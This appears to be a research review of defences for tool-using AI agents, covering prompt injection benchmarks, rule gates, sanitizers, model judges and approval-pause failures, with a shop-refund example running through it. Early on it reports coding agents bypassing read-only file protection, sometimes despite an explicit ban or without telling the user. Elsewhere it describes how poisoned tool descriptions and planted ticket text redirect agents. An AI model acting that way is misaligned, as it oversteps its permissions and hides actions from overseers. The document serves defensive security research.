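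In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) examined coding agents that go beyond what the user asked for. They cut each of 100 real coding sessions partway through, then continued it with another model playing the user and supplying the tool results. In one scenario, the agent needed to edit a file but got a read-only error. With no written rule about such files, the three models took steps to get round the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions.

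Lim and Neo then repeated the scenario with an explicit ban in the project's CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions that coding agents read. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped completely, with no violations in 100 sessions each. Kimi K3 still broke the rule in 13. In one of these sessions, it acknowledged the ban and then reasoned, "I need to work around it." In another, it removed the protection out of habit, reread the rule, and left the file alone.

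This is the best evidence here in favour of prompts. One sentence took two recent models from almost always breaking the protection to never breaking it. But 100 sessions can't rule out a small failure rate. A model that broke the rule 3% of the time would have about a 5% chance of getting through all 100 without a violation. A 3% failure rate may be acceptable for a source file that a developer can restore, but it probably isn't for refunds to strangers.

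The read-only setting was also a kind of gate, because it made the operating system block the edit. It failed because the agent could change the setting. In one session, GPT-5.6 Terra found that a flag was protecting the file, cleared the flag, and continued without telling the user. The setting therefore did not meet Anderson's requirement that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof. A gate that the agent has permission to switch off depends on the agent's restraint, just as an instruction in the prompt does.

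Lim and Neo found less overreach in two other scenarios. Agents used a colleague's login details in 1 to 6 of 100 sessions, and in 6 to 31 of 100 they changed files when the user had only asked a question. Both the simulated user and the judge were DeepSeek models, which could affect the comparison between DeepSeek V4 Pro and the other models.

### Text filters as a middle case

Text filters run outside the agent's model, so the agent can't ignore them, but they still have to judge the attacker's wording.

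Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, tested filters against poisoned tool descriptions. Many agents find tools through the Model Context Protocol, a standard in which each tool has a description of what it does and how to use it. An attacker who publishes or alters a tool can add an instruction to its description. A weather tool's description might claim that the agent has to list the files on the user's desktop to keep the weather data current. When the user asks for a forecast, the agent lists the files because it takes this to be part of using the tool.

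The benchmark has 32 such attacks, which Liu and colleagues ran five times on each of eight models. They counted an attack as successful only if it left evidence on the test computer, such as a new file or a record of data sent out. Without a filter, the average success rate ranged from 72% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o.

They then added a filter based on Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, to two of the agents. The attack success rate fell from 99.7% to 84.4% for GPT-4o but rose from 98.0% to 99.8% for a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models are old, and newer ones may resist these attacks better.

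Liu and colleagues suggest that the filter interfered with Gemini's own tendency to refuse. The rise amounts to about three runs out of 160, so chance explains it at least as well. They argue more convincingly that the filter had so little effect because the planted instruction reads like an ordinary technical requirement, such as a tool needing to read a password file to configure itself, and contains nothing obviously malicious to detect.

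A gate could refuse to let any tool read the password file, however reasonable the description sounds. The study didn't test a gate, and some of its attacks would be harder for one to block. If the agent's job involves deleting files, for example, the gate needs a rule that separates the files the user wants deleted from the ones the attacker chose.

### What prompts do better

A gate can't enforce every instruction. The airline policy in Yu and colleagues' tests tells the agent to list the details of a change before asking the customer to agree. Software can check that the customer said yes, but the rules in those tests couldn't reliably check that the agent had listed the details first. The shop will have many instructions like this, such as being patient with angry customers or explaining a refusal clearly.

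Turning a written policy into code can also distort its meaning. The retail policy says to authenticate the customer at the start of the conversation. One extracted rule blocked every tool until the agent had done this, including the two customer lookup tools it needed to authenticate anyone. A model reading the same sentence in a prompt would be unlikely to make that mistake. Yu and colleagues' software repaired this rule, and it repaired or rejected 37% of the extracted airline rules and 13% of the retail ones for similar faults. But one rule that passed the checks still blocked some legitimate cabin upgrades. The policy bans changes to the flights on a basic-economy ticket, and the same tool changes both flights and cabins.

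A prompt also lets the agent plan. If a customer claims 150 dollars and the agent knows about the limit, it can say from the start that a staff member will review the claim. An agent that doesn't know might promise the money, request the refund, and then have to retract the promise when the gate holds the request. *ElephantBroker* makes this argument for its advisory rules, since an agent told why an action is restricted can propose an alternative. A gate can supply some of this information later by returning the violated rule with the denial, as Yu and colleagues' gate does.

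A gate also has less to block when the agent follows its prompt. In Lim and Neo's test, the written ban eliminated GPT-5.6 Terra's attempts to bypass the file protection, so a gate would have had nothing to block. The benefit is smaller with a weaker model. Yu and colleagues' gate blocked 226 calls in 250 airline runs even though the agent had the policy in its prompt.

Those refusals cause problems besides delay. In two attacked runs with Llama, the agent kept requesting changes, and the gate kept refusing them, until the conversation grew too long for the model to process. In another run, with gemma, the gate wrongly refused to delete a file that the user wanted deleted, and the agent then deleted a different file that nobody had asked it to delete. The gate allowed that deletion because the file's number appeared in the user's request as an item number in a list.

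The shop should therefore put its refund limit in both the prompt and the gate. Keeping it out of the prompt protects little, because an attacker who may get the agent to reveal the limit could also find it by trying different amounts. The prompt and the gate should take the number from the same settings file. If the shop raises the limit to 150 dollars in the gate but leaves it at 100 in the prompt, the agent will keep sending customers to staff for refunds it could have issued itself, and the log will contain no blocked call that reveals the mistake.

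## Benchmark tests with manipulated inputs

Before the shop trusts a gate with refunds, it needs to know how often planted text gets past the gate and how much ordinary work the gate stops. Researchers usually measure both with benchmarks, and they use AgentDojo most often for gates.

### How an AgentDojo test works

*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains four simulated environments: an office workspace with email and a calendar, a Slack chat, a travel agency and a bank. Each has its own data and tools that read or change that data.

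Each test pairs a user task with an injection task, which is the attacker's goal. In the simulated bank, the user task might be to pay a bill stored in a text file, and the injection task might be to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The test software hides the attacker's instruction in data the agent will read, such as the bill. In the standard attack, the instruction is worded as an important message to do the attacker's task first. The agent then makes its tool calls in the simulation.

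When the agent finishes, ordinary code checks the bank's data to see whether the attacker received money and whether the agent paid the bill. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that manipulated the agent might also manipulate the judge.

The tests produce three scores. The attack success rate is the share of pairs in which the attacker achieves their goal. The other two are the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack, and the share it completes under attack without harmful side effects. Developers need to look at attack success and completed tasks together, because blocking every call would stop every attack but also keep the agent from completing user tasks.

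The first version had 97 user tasks and 27 injection tasks. Pairing each user task with every injection task in the same environment gave 629 cases, and the current version has more than 900. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes a useful control, which is to give the agent each injection task as an ordinary request. If the agent can't do the task even then, a failed attack isn't evidence about its defences. In the first tests, for example, no attack got GPT-4o to both book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email out the user's personal information, and it often managed only one of the two. More capable models were generally easier to attack, partly because they were better at carrying out the attacker's instructions.

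Small changes in wording also affect how often an attack succeeds, so a success rate describes a particular attack on a particular model. A generic version of the standard attack succeeded against GPT-4o in 45.8% of cases. The rate fell to 23.7% when the planted text addressed GPT-4o as Claude, and was 47.7% when the text named both the model and the user correctly.

Debenedetti and colleagues also tried a simple defence called a tool filter. Before the agent reads any outside data, the model picks the tools it needs for the user's task, and the software removes the rest. This cut the attack success rate to 7.5%, mainly because many user tasks only read data while the attacks had to change something. In 17% of cases, the tools for the user's task were enough to carry out the attack. The shop has the same problem, since its agent needs the refund tool for honest customers.

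### What labels cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES, their system of trust labels, with GPT-4o and an attack that named the tools the agent should call. They paired each user task with every injection task in its environment, making more than 629 pairs. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 152 of them, less than a quarter. With FIDES and its policy checks, no attacks succeeded.

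Two choices helped produce that zero. Costa and colleagues labelled a field as untrusted if any AgentDojo attack targeted it, so the gate had correct information about where attacks would come from, which an organization labelling its own data would not have. They also removed by hand all three successes that AgentDojo's code reported against FIDES, so the zero means that no attack broke the policy. In general, some of the cases they removed were scoring errors, in which the code counted an attack even though the gate had blocked the call. In others, the agent did what the attacker wanted but the policy permitted it, as with a Slack message that contained no link.

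When no attack was present, FIDES reduced the share of user tasks completed from 84% to 50%, averaged over the four environments. When Costa and colleagues added the same checks to an ordinary agent, which reads untrusted text directly, the share fell to 42%. Many of the banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in an untrusted file, as with the bill, so the gate correctly blocks the payment. Other failures were GPT-4o's mistakes, such as confusing variable names. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%.

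CaMeL, which also tracks where data came from, shows a similar pattern. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) quote its published scores with GPT-4o because they couldn't fully reproduce them. In those scores, no attacks succeeded and the agent completed 53.6% of user tasks, compared with 83.0% for GPT-4o without a defence in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' own runs. CaMeL also used about 2.8 times as much input text as an undefended agent, which raises its cost because model providers charge by the amount of text.

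### Counting approvals instead of lost tasks

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* argues that these comparisons overstate how much defences reduce task completion. They count a blocked call as a failed task, as if nobody could approve it, but let the undefended agent act as if every call had been approved. Many real agents ask for approval only for some calls. GitHub Copilot's chat in Visual Studio Code, for example, runs tools that only read data but asks the user before running others. A gate that can recognise safe calls saves the user work compared with an agent that asks every time.

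The paper measures this by the share of AgentDojo tasks an agent completes with no approvals and the total number of approvals across the tasks it completes. With the model o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks without approval and needed about 48 approvals. Adding label checks raised the share to 35.5% and cut the approvals to about 32. FIDES reached 50.1% with about 19 approvals.

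The paper's own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% with about 17. It runs on top of FIDES but gives the planning model the labels and the policy, so that the model can avoid routes the gate would block. It can also ask the user to endorse untrusted data. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten actions. But a user who endorses an email without noticing the planted text in it lets that text direct every later call.

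With o4-mini and unlimited approvals, Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES (73.2% against 75.7%) but needed about 19 approvals instead of 37. The approval counts include only tasks that succeeded, and the figures come from runs without attacks. The paper's claim that no attack succeeds on AgentDojo depends on the design of the gate and on an assumption that people would reject any malicious call it sent them.

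The paper did measure attacks in WASP, a benchmark for web-browsing agents. Its 84 cases use simulated copies of GitLab, a site for software projects, and Reddit, a discussion forum. An attack counted as successful if it diverted the agent from its task, even if the attacker didn't achieve their goal. Without Prudentia, 14.6% to 29.2% of attacks succeeded on GitLab and 36.1% to 61.1% on Reddit, depending on the model. With Prudentia, none succeeded, and the agent needed no approvals. The agent also completed at least as many tasks as before, because the planted text no longer distracted it.

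WASP suits this defence unusually well because its only user tasks are posting a comment and upvoting a post, and the agent can do both without reading what strangers have written. A support agent, by contrast, has to act on the contents of a ticket.

### Assuming the attacker already controls the agent

A live test measures the model and the gate together. An attack may fail because the model ignored the planted text, leaving the gate nothing to block. *Sapien* separates the two by assuming that the attacker already controls the agent completely and checking whether the gate's policy permits any sequence of calls that reaches the attacker's goal.

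To answer this question, software first checks whether the policy forbids a tool the attack needs. It then replays the attack sequence supplied by AgentDojo and checks whether the policy allows it. If neither check answers the question, an attacking agent searches for another way to carry out the attack. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand. They also assumed that the attacker could fool every language model that reads untrusted text, including the gate's own yes-or-no judges.

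On 949 AgentDojo cases, the policies ruled out between 93.2% and 95.2% of attacks, depending on which of four models wrote them. The remaining 5% to 7% are attacks the policies would allow, whether or not they would succeed against any model, so this result is no worse than a live test in which no attacks succeeded. With the policies, agents completed only one to five fewer of the 97 user tasks.

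A plain list of permitted tools, written for each task, ruled out 82.7% to 86.8% of the same attacks. This fits Debenedetti and colleagues' finding that the tools needed for the user's task are enough to carry out the attack in only 17% of cases. Even a crude gate can therefore score well on AgentDojo.

For a harder test, *Sapien* used Toolathlon, a benchmark of longer office and software tasks, and added 212 attacks that misuse the tools each task needs. With Gemini 3.8 Flash, *Sapien*'s policies ruled out 64.6% of the attacks, while the lists ruled out 32.4%. The 64.6% figure is probably the better guide for the shop, though an agent with only a few narrow tools should be easier to restrict than one with hundreds.

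Most of the attacks that remained possible on AgentDojo depended on the meaning of text, such as the body of a message. One attacker goal, which is only to make the agent output a certain sentence, accounted for 36% of them. That goal involves no tool call, and *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* notes that Shi and colleagues' Progent doesn't cover attacks without tool calls either. Another 16% of the remaining attacks used reading tools that the policies had left open, for example to visit a web page the attacker chose.

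The gate rarely blocked anything in ordinary AgentDojo use, with 54 refusals in 388 runs. However, 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed, often because the gate had blocked the one action the user wanted. Including the time to write a policy, an average AgentDojo task took 66 to 144 seconds with *Sapien*, compared with 12 to 62 seconds without it.

### The minimizer and the sanitizer

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a much simpler defence, which uses a language model before and after each tool call. The first step, called the minimizer, reads the user's task, the tool's description and the proposed arguments, and removes private information the task doesn't need from the arguments. The second step, called the sanitizer, rewrites the tool's result to leave out anything that looks like a planted instruction, and the agent sees only the rewritten version.

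They call both parts firewalls and present them as a simplification of the design by Abdelnabi and colleagues. Only the minimizer acts on tool calls, and it can change a call but not refuse it. The sanitizer filters text. In the shop, the minimizer might remove a customer's home address from an outgoing message, while the sanitizer would try to delete the passage about a 900-dollar refund before the agent read the ticket.

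On AgentDojo's 949 cases with GPT-4o, 57.7% of attacks succeeded without a defence. The minimizer alone reduced this to 18.2%, mostly by stopping attempts to send out private data. The sanitizer reduced it to zero, with or without the minimizer. When there was no attack, the agent completed 83.0% of user tasks without a defence, 70.0% with the minimizer, 74.1% with the sanitizer and 58.4% with both. Adding the minimizer to the sanitizer therefore prevented no further attacks in this test, and it lowered task completion by about 16 percentage points because the minimizer sometimes removed details the tool needed.

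The sanitizer increased the share of tasks completed under attack from 50.0% to 69.2%. Some of the apparent drop in completed tasks without attacks may also be due to chance. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found nine tasks that the agent failed repeatedly with the sanitizer, and they attributed only two of these failures to the sanitizer's deletions. In the other seven, the agent still had the necessary information but made a mistake.

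They ran the sanitizer on three more benchmarks:

- On τ-bench, which simulates customer service and to which they added attacks that steal data, attack success fell from 56.1% to zero. The agent completed 59.1% of tasks without an attack, up from 51.7%.
- On InjecAgent, which feeds the agent prepared tool results, attack success fell from 8.3% to 0.3% for the basic attacks and from 3.8% to zero for the enhanced ones.
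- On Agent Security Bench, with 400 cases, attack success fell from 68.8% to 16.3%, and completed tasks fell from 72.8% to 64.3%.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues claim "perfect security" on all four benchmarks in their abstract, which doesn't match the 16.3%. They say this is because many of the remaining "attacks" on Agent Security Bench use harmless tools, so the sanitizer has nothing suspicious to remove. That is plausible given how this benchmark works.

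### Why the benchmarks are too easy

Bhagwatkar and colleagues conclude that the tests are too weak if two short prompts can do this well. On AgentDojo, CaMeL and their sanitizer both scored zero, and PromptArmor, which uses a model to find and delete planted instructions, scored 0.47%. The benchmark can hardly rank defences when several score this close to perfect. Many of its attacks are also easy to spot because they use conspicuous tags and formatting.

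To show how much this hides, they wrote stronger attacks, including some designed with knowledge of the defence, and ran them in the Slack environment. The attack success rate rose to 30.0% against the sanitizer and 75.5% against PromptArmor, even though the two defences had differed by no more than half a percentage point on AgentDojo.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues also found faults in the scoring. Some AgentDojo attacks overwrite information that the agent needs. If the planted text replaces the amounts in a bill, the agent can't pay the bill correctly even if it ignores the attacker. In a Slack task, the code checks that the recipient has exactly one new message, so an agent that sends the right message and then an extra one fails. After they fixed such cases, the share of tasks that undefended GPT-4o completed under attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. Some of the harm previously attributed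 to attacks was therefore measurement error.

Agent Security Bench has a more serious problem, because it adds the attacker's tools to the set the agent has chosen, then counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose freely from all the tools, including the attacker's, the attack success rate fell from 73.6% to 9.3% without any defence. The benchmark also gives a full score for task completion to an agent that simply calls every ordinary tool. InjecAgent doesn't measure task completion at all, so a gate that refused everything would look ideal. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend that researchers stop using these two benchmarks and use a corrected version of AgentDojo.

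Debenedetti and colleagues warned in 2024 that it is easy to build a defence against a particular attack. They designed AgentDojo so that researchers could add new attacks aimed at each new defence. But the main tests of both FIDES and the sanitizer used attacks that came with the benchmark.

### Attacks chosen by a gate's own authors

Some developers write their own tests instead. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that searches the arguments of each tool call for 22 suspicious patterns, such as a command that tampers with a database or a path to a password file. The gate then applies the operator's rules and can allow the call, block it or hold it for a person to review.

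Aegis blocked all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues compiled. It also blocked 6 of 500 harmless calls, or 1.2%. All six were database queries that used "or" between two conditions, which resembles a common database attack. On a local installation, Aegis added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of checks took no more than 23.1 milliseconds. These delays are negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

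The false-block rate and the delay are useful measurements, but the 48 blocked attacks are weak evidence. Yuan and colleagues drew the attacks from published lists of known techniques, and the gate searches for largely the same ones. Even honest testers who know which patterns a gate contains tend to think of attacks that match them. They can also keep improving the gate until it passes every test, which guarantees a perfect score. A call for a 900-dollar refund contains no database command or password file, so the shop would have to write its own rule to stop it, and the 48 attacks don't measure how good that rule would be.

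Developers' tests of their own defenses are more credible when they report failures than when they report a perfect score, because developers have little reason to invent weaknesses. *Sapien* reports that its policies left about a third of the Toolathlon attacks possible, and the same researchers wrote both the attacks and the policies. Bhagwatkar and colleagues reported that attacks against their own sanitizer succeeded 30.0% of the time.

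Aravind reports 92.9% accuracy for *AgentWall*, based on the 13 correct verdicts out of 14 described earlier. A script sent calls straight to the gate, with no agent and no planted text. The accuracy figure isn't the share of attacks blocked, since three of the 14 tests were harmless calls that the gate should have allowed, one checked its limit on repeated calls, and another checked whether it detected a new rule. The gate took an average of 0.2 milliseconds per decision.

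### How much a perfect score can show

Suppose a gate really lets through a share *p* of attacks. If the attacks are independent, the chance that it stops all *n* of them is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. To find the highest rate that a perfect score leaves reasonably possible, set this chance to 5%. For the 48 attacks on Aegis:

$$(1-p)^{48} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/48} \approx 0.06$$

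A gate that let through 6% of such attacks would still get a perfect score about one time in 20. At 95% confidence, then, a perfect score shows only that the gate lets through less than about 6% of them, which is a much weaker claim than "blocks all attacks". If a shop received 1,000 such attacks, 60 could succeed without contradicting the test result.

To lower the upper limit on its miss rate to 1%, a gate would have to stop 299 independent attacks without a miss, or 2,995 to lower it to 0.1%. In a smaller test, *AgentWall* correctly refused six dangerous commands and file requests, which leaves a miss rate of up to 39% possible. Its 13 correct verdicts out of 14 are consistent with a true accuracy anywhere from 66% to 99.8%.

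Likewise, six false blocks in 500 is consistent with a true rate between about 0.4% and 2.6%. If the shop's calls resemble those in the test, an agent that makes 200 calls a day would have roughly one to five wrongly blocked daily.

AgentDojo has more cases, but they aren't independent, so they provide weaker evidence than the same number of independent cases would. No successes in 629 independent cases would put the upper limit on the attack success rate at 0.5%. But AgentDojo's first version has only 27 attacker goals, which it repeats with different user tasks and usually the same planted wording. If all the cases with the same goal succeeded or failed together, the test would be equivalent to only 27 independent attacks, and the limit would be about 10%. The correct limit is probably between the two.

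The calculation also assumes that future attacks resemble the tested ones. Attackers look for whatever works, so blocking even thousands of copies of a known attack doesn't establish an upper bound on the success rate of a new one.

### The results together

For each defence, the table gives attack success and completed tasks, first without the defence and then with it. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took CaMeL's defended scores from the published results, but its undefended figures come from their own runs. "Superseded" means the developer has since released a more capable replacement.

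| Defence | Model | Test | Attack success | Ordinary tasks completed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | GPT-4o (superseded) | AgentDojo, 949 cases | 57.7% → 6.8% | 83.0% → 73.1% | Not reported |
| FIDES | GPT-4o (superseded) | AgentDojo, attack names the tools | 152 cases → 0 | 84% → 50% | Not reported |
| CaMeL | GPT-4o (superseded) | AgentDojo | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 53.6% | 2.5 times the sanitizer's running time |
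| Minimizer | GPT-4o (superseded) | AgentDojo, 949 cases | 57.7% → 18.2% | 83.0% → 70.0% | Not reported |
| Sanitizer | GPT-4o (superseded) | AgentDojo, 949 cases | 57.7% → 0% | 83.0% → 74.1% | See CaMeL |
| Prudentia | o3-mini (superseded) | AgentDojo, no attacks | Not measured | 24.3% → 59.1% with no approvals | Not reported |
| Prudentia | o4-mini (superseded) | WASP, 48 GitLab cases | 25.0% → 0% | 64.6% → 72.9% | Similar number of steps |
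| Prudentia | o4-mini (superseded) | WASP, 36 Reddit cases | 52.8% → 0% | 36.1% → 63.9% | Similar number of steps |
| *Sapien* | Gemini 3.8 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 5 (both Claude models superseded) | AgentDojo, 949 cases, agent already hijacked | 100% → 5–7% still possible | 1–5 fewer of 97 | 12–62 s → 66–144 s per task |
| *Sapien* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Toolathlon, 212 cases, agent already hijacked | 100% → 35% still possible | Within 4% of no policy | 548 s → 679 s per task |
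| Aegis | Not specified | 48 attacks and 500 harmless calls | 0 of 48 with the gate | 6 harmless calls blocked | 8.3 ms per call (median) |
| *AgentWall* | None | 14 calls | Not measured | 1 call refused instead of held | 0.2 ms per call (average) |

Comparing figures down a column is not a sound way to rank the defences. Even without a defence, the attack success rate for GPT-4o on AgentDojo was 47.7% in one study, 57.7% in another and under 25% in a third, because the studies used different attacks and sets of cases. Comparing the two figures within a row is safer.

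The age of the models matters more for some results than others. A rule gate treats a 900-dollar refund the same way whichever model requested it, so its refusals should carry over to newer agents. The number of completed tasks may not carry over, since FIDES did noticeably better on travel tasks when only the model was switched to o1. The sanitizer's scores are the hardest to carry over, because a language model does the filtering and the attacks it removed were easy to recognise.

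## Tests aimed at the gate itself

A shop that doesn't fully trust one gate can use two, such as a set of rules followed by a model judge. If a bad refund gets past the rules, the judge may still stop it. The more the two gates miss the same bad refunds, the less the second one adds.

### When two gates miss the same actions

Suppose the rules miss 10% of bad refunds and the judge misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both gates miss 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.5% of bad refunds, or 5 in every 1,000. But some refunds may be hard for both gates to recognise. The correlation φ measures this overlap. It is zero if a miss by one gate says nothing about the other, and positive if the two tend to miss together. For miss rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the share that both miss is

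$$P_{\text{both}} = p_1 p_2 + \varphi\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

With φ = 0.3, the joint rate is 0.005 + 0.3 × 0.065, or about 2.5%. The shop would then lose about 25 refunds in every 1,000 instead of 5. In the worst case, the rules miss everything the judge misses, so the joint rate is 5% and the rules add nothing.

In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) measured this overlap on 1,119 actions that an agent might propose, 560 of which a gate should block. The actions came from three sets: the 300-case benchmark for AgentTrust, a gate that Yang develops; 630 cases that the same project wrote later; and an "external" set of 189 cases covering cloud accounts, databases and software pipelines. The rule gate was AgentTrust's list of 174 text patterns. The four judges were GPT-5.5 and three Claude models of different sizes.

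The rules missed 13.4% of the bad actions and one of the judges missed 10.5%. Both missed the same 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Two judges that each missed 10.5% would both have missed 1.1% if their misses were independent, but they both missed 5.2%. The median correlation (φ) was 0.01 between the rules and a judge, and 0.43 between two judges. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since a DeepSeek model's misses overlapped with the other judges' about as much as the Claude models' misses overlapped with one another.

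Yang also converts the joint miss rate into a number of independent gates:

$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{both}}}{\ln \sqrt{p_1 p_2}}$$

In the shop's example, *n* is 2 if the misses are independent and about 1.4 if φ is 0.3. In the study, *n* was 1.2 to 1.4 for pairs of judges and 1.9 to 2.1 for the rules and a judge. Adding the rules to three judges stopped another 17 to 28 of the 560 bad actions, depending on which three judges were used. Adding the fourth judge instead stopped another 0 to 13.

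These results favour pairing a judge with a rule gate rather than with a second judge, but the study's formal tests of whether rules and judges fail independently were inconclusive. On a separate set of risky shell commands from another team, their failures overlapped more, about midway between independence and complete overlap.

Improving one gate may not improve the pair. An extra set of cloud rules cut the rule gate's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the judges already caught every additional action the new rules stopped. A developer who tested only the rules would have reported progress even though the shop was no safer.

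A test's result can also depend on how it counts actions held for human review. The GPT-5.5 judge sent 47 of the 560 bad actions to a person. Its miss rate is 1.4% if the person stops them all, but 9.8% if nobody reviews them and they go ahead. The figures for φ and *n* above use the stricter count, which treats a held action as a miss. That count also suits an organization whose staff approve everything at busy times.

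A second gate also adds its own false blocks, because either gate can stop a legitimate action. *Parallax* (2026) tested a gate with several tiers on 50 ordinary actions, such as writing files and sending email. The gate blocked none of them in its default setting, but it blocked 18 when a classifier checked every type of action. Fourteen of those blocks came from the classifier, which was trained to find planted instructions in text and mistook ordinary actions for attacks. The default setting sends the action types that confuse the classifier to a later check instead.

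### Rules outside the field they were written for

AgentTrust's rules missed about 6% of bad actions in each of the first two collections and 52.9% (46 of 87) in the external one. The low figures overstate how well the rules work, because developers had tuned them on the first collection and added missing rules after testing on the second. The high figure mostly measures a gap in coverage, because the default rules were not designed to cover cloud systems. A shop would have the same problem if it wrote careful rules for refunds and then gave its agent a tool for issuing store credit that those rules didn't cover.

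Yang states that nobody adapted an attack to the gates during the study, and that someone who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. The near-zero correlation between rules and judges is therefore an average over the collected cases, whereas an attacker can search for a single action that both gates miss. Denying by default would close part of this gap.

The model used as a judge can change without the shop doing anything. Yang requested Claude Opus 5 for 112 batches, but an older model, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign of the switch was a field recording which model had replied. Test conditions also affected results. Claude Sonnet 4.6, under the same recorded version, raised false alarms on 6 of 379 harmless actions in one round of tests and on 76 in another. The shop should record which model gave each verdict and repeat its tests when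 that model or its prompt changes.

### A refund during the approval pause

Even good rules and judges can't stop an action that runs before they check it. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested whether agent frameworks, the software that runs an agent's loop, actually wait when they pause for a person's approval.

The six frameworks were LangGraph, its JavaScript version LangGraph.js, LlamaIndex Workflows, Microsoft Agent Framework, OpenAI Agents SDK and CrewAI. CrewAI collects a person's comments only after a tool has run, so it had no advance approval to test. The other five can run several branches of work at once, and they all failed because a pause for approval stops only the branch that requires it. Actions on parallel branches go ahead while the person is still deciding.

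Khan tested this under attack by giving a support agent a ticket with a planted instruction to issue a refund. The test ran four models 100 times each in LangGraph, with the approval request on one branch and the refund on another. GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 19, Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in none. In all 121 runs with such a request, the refund went through during the pause for approval, and rejecting it afterwards had no effect.

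Newer models might be fooled less often, but the framework would treat their requests the same way. Whether an action waits for the decision depends on where the approval sits in the workflow. In 1,000 randomly generated LangGraph workflows, all 577 actions that shared a step with the pause ran before the decision, while none of the 363 actions that came after the approval on the same branch did. The shop should therefore put the approval directly before the refund on the same branch.

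A developer who does this still has to watch for repeated actions. After an approval, both versions of LangGraph restart the paused step from its beginning. If that step sent an 80-dollar refund before asking for approval of something else, it sends the refund again. Microsoft's and OpenAI's frameworks avoid this by saving completed work, and LlamaIndex Workflows also resumed without repeating it. Cancelling a run is also unreliable, because in all five Python frameworks a tool running in the background could finish its action after the user had seen the run cancelled.

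How often the parallel requests occur without an attacker depends on the task. On three tasks written to make them likely, 215 of 1,200 runs executed an action during the pause. In customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the models usually looked things up first and made changes one at a time. None of the 71 batches with a gated action also contained a harmless lookup, although 9 of GPT-4o's 52 batches contained two or more changes. An ordinary support agent would probably trigger the failure rarely, so it is easy to overlook in testing.

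### Moving the decision outside the framework

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a separate program that every tool must ask before it acts. A request identifies the run, the particular action and whether a person must approve it. SoundGate checks these in a fixed order:

```
run cancelled?              -> refuse
action already released?    -> refuse as a duplicate
action already rejected?    -> refuse
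approval needed?            -> hold until a person decides
otherwise                   -> release
```

The refund tool contacts the payment service only after a release, no matter which branch sends the request or whether a restarted step sends it again.

With SoundGate in place, no refund went through in any of the 400 attacked runs. In 279 of those runs the model never made the dangerous request, so only the other 121 tested the gate. SoundGate also prevented all 215 early actions in the runs without an attacker. In a small check on ordinary customer-service tasks, it released all 20 legitimate changes, with a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds.

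The guarantee holds only under complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a tool, its actions bypass the gate without warning. Khan therefore also tested setups in which the operating system blocks a tool's network connections to everything except SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with an error, which the developer will notice. Files and other local channels need separate restrictions.

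The shop also has to name each action sensibly. If it gives every attempt a new name, SoundGate can't recognise a repeated refund. If it uses only the order number and a customer returns two items from one order on different days, SoundGate may refuse the second refund as a duplicate, at least if both requests belong to the same run. A name that combines the order with the returned item would avoid both problems.

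Random testing during development found a serious fault in SoundGate. If a tool resubmitted a held action and marked it as needing no approval, SoundGate released it, and a later approval could release it again. After fixing this, Khan compared the program with a formal model over 12 million random operations and found no differences. A separate search of about 75 million of the model's states found no violations. The part of SoundGate that makes decisions is small enough to check in these ways, which meets Anderson's third requirement. The proofs cover the model, and the evidence that the running program matches it comes from testing.

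### When an approved action does more than its text

A gate can hold an action until someone approves it and still not control what the action does. Wang (2026), in *Approval Laundering*, tested this in Claude Code without an attacker. Wang used saved permission rules in place of a person's approvals and built into each test a way for the result to exceed the permission.

In one test, the agent had permission to run an exact command that saved a set of changes to a project. The project contained a script that ran at every save and added a file not listed in the permission. In 9 of 20 runs, the agent issued the approved command and the extra file was saved with the other changes. The gate had compared the command with the permission correctly, but neither included the script's effect.

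Wang then tried a fix called Approval Token, which ties an approval to a particular agent, session, tool and set of arguments, and gives it an expiry time. The table shows where it helped.

| How the result went beyond the permission | Runs | Effect of the token |
|---|---|---|
| A permitted command ran a script that read another file | 20 of 20 | None |
| An exact approved command saved an extra file | 9 of 20 | Stopped 1 of the 9 |
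| An approved program name led to a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| A helper agent used the main agent's permission | 18 of 19 | Stopped all |
| A later session used a saved permission | 20 of 20 | Stopped all |
| The agent tried a different tool for network access | 0 of 19 | Claude Code already blocked it |

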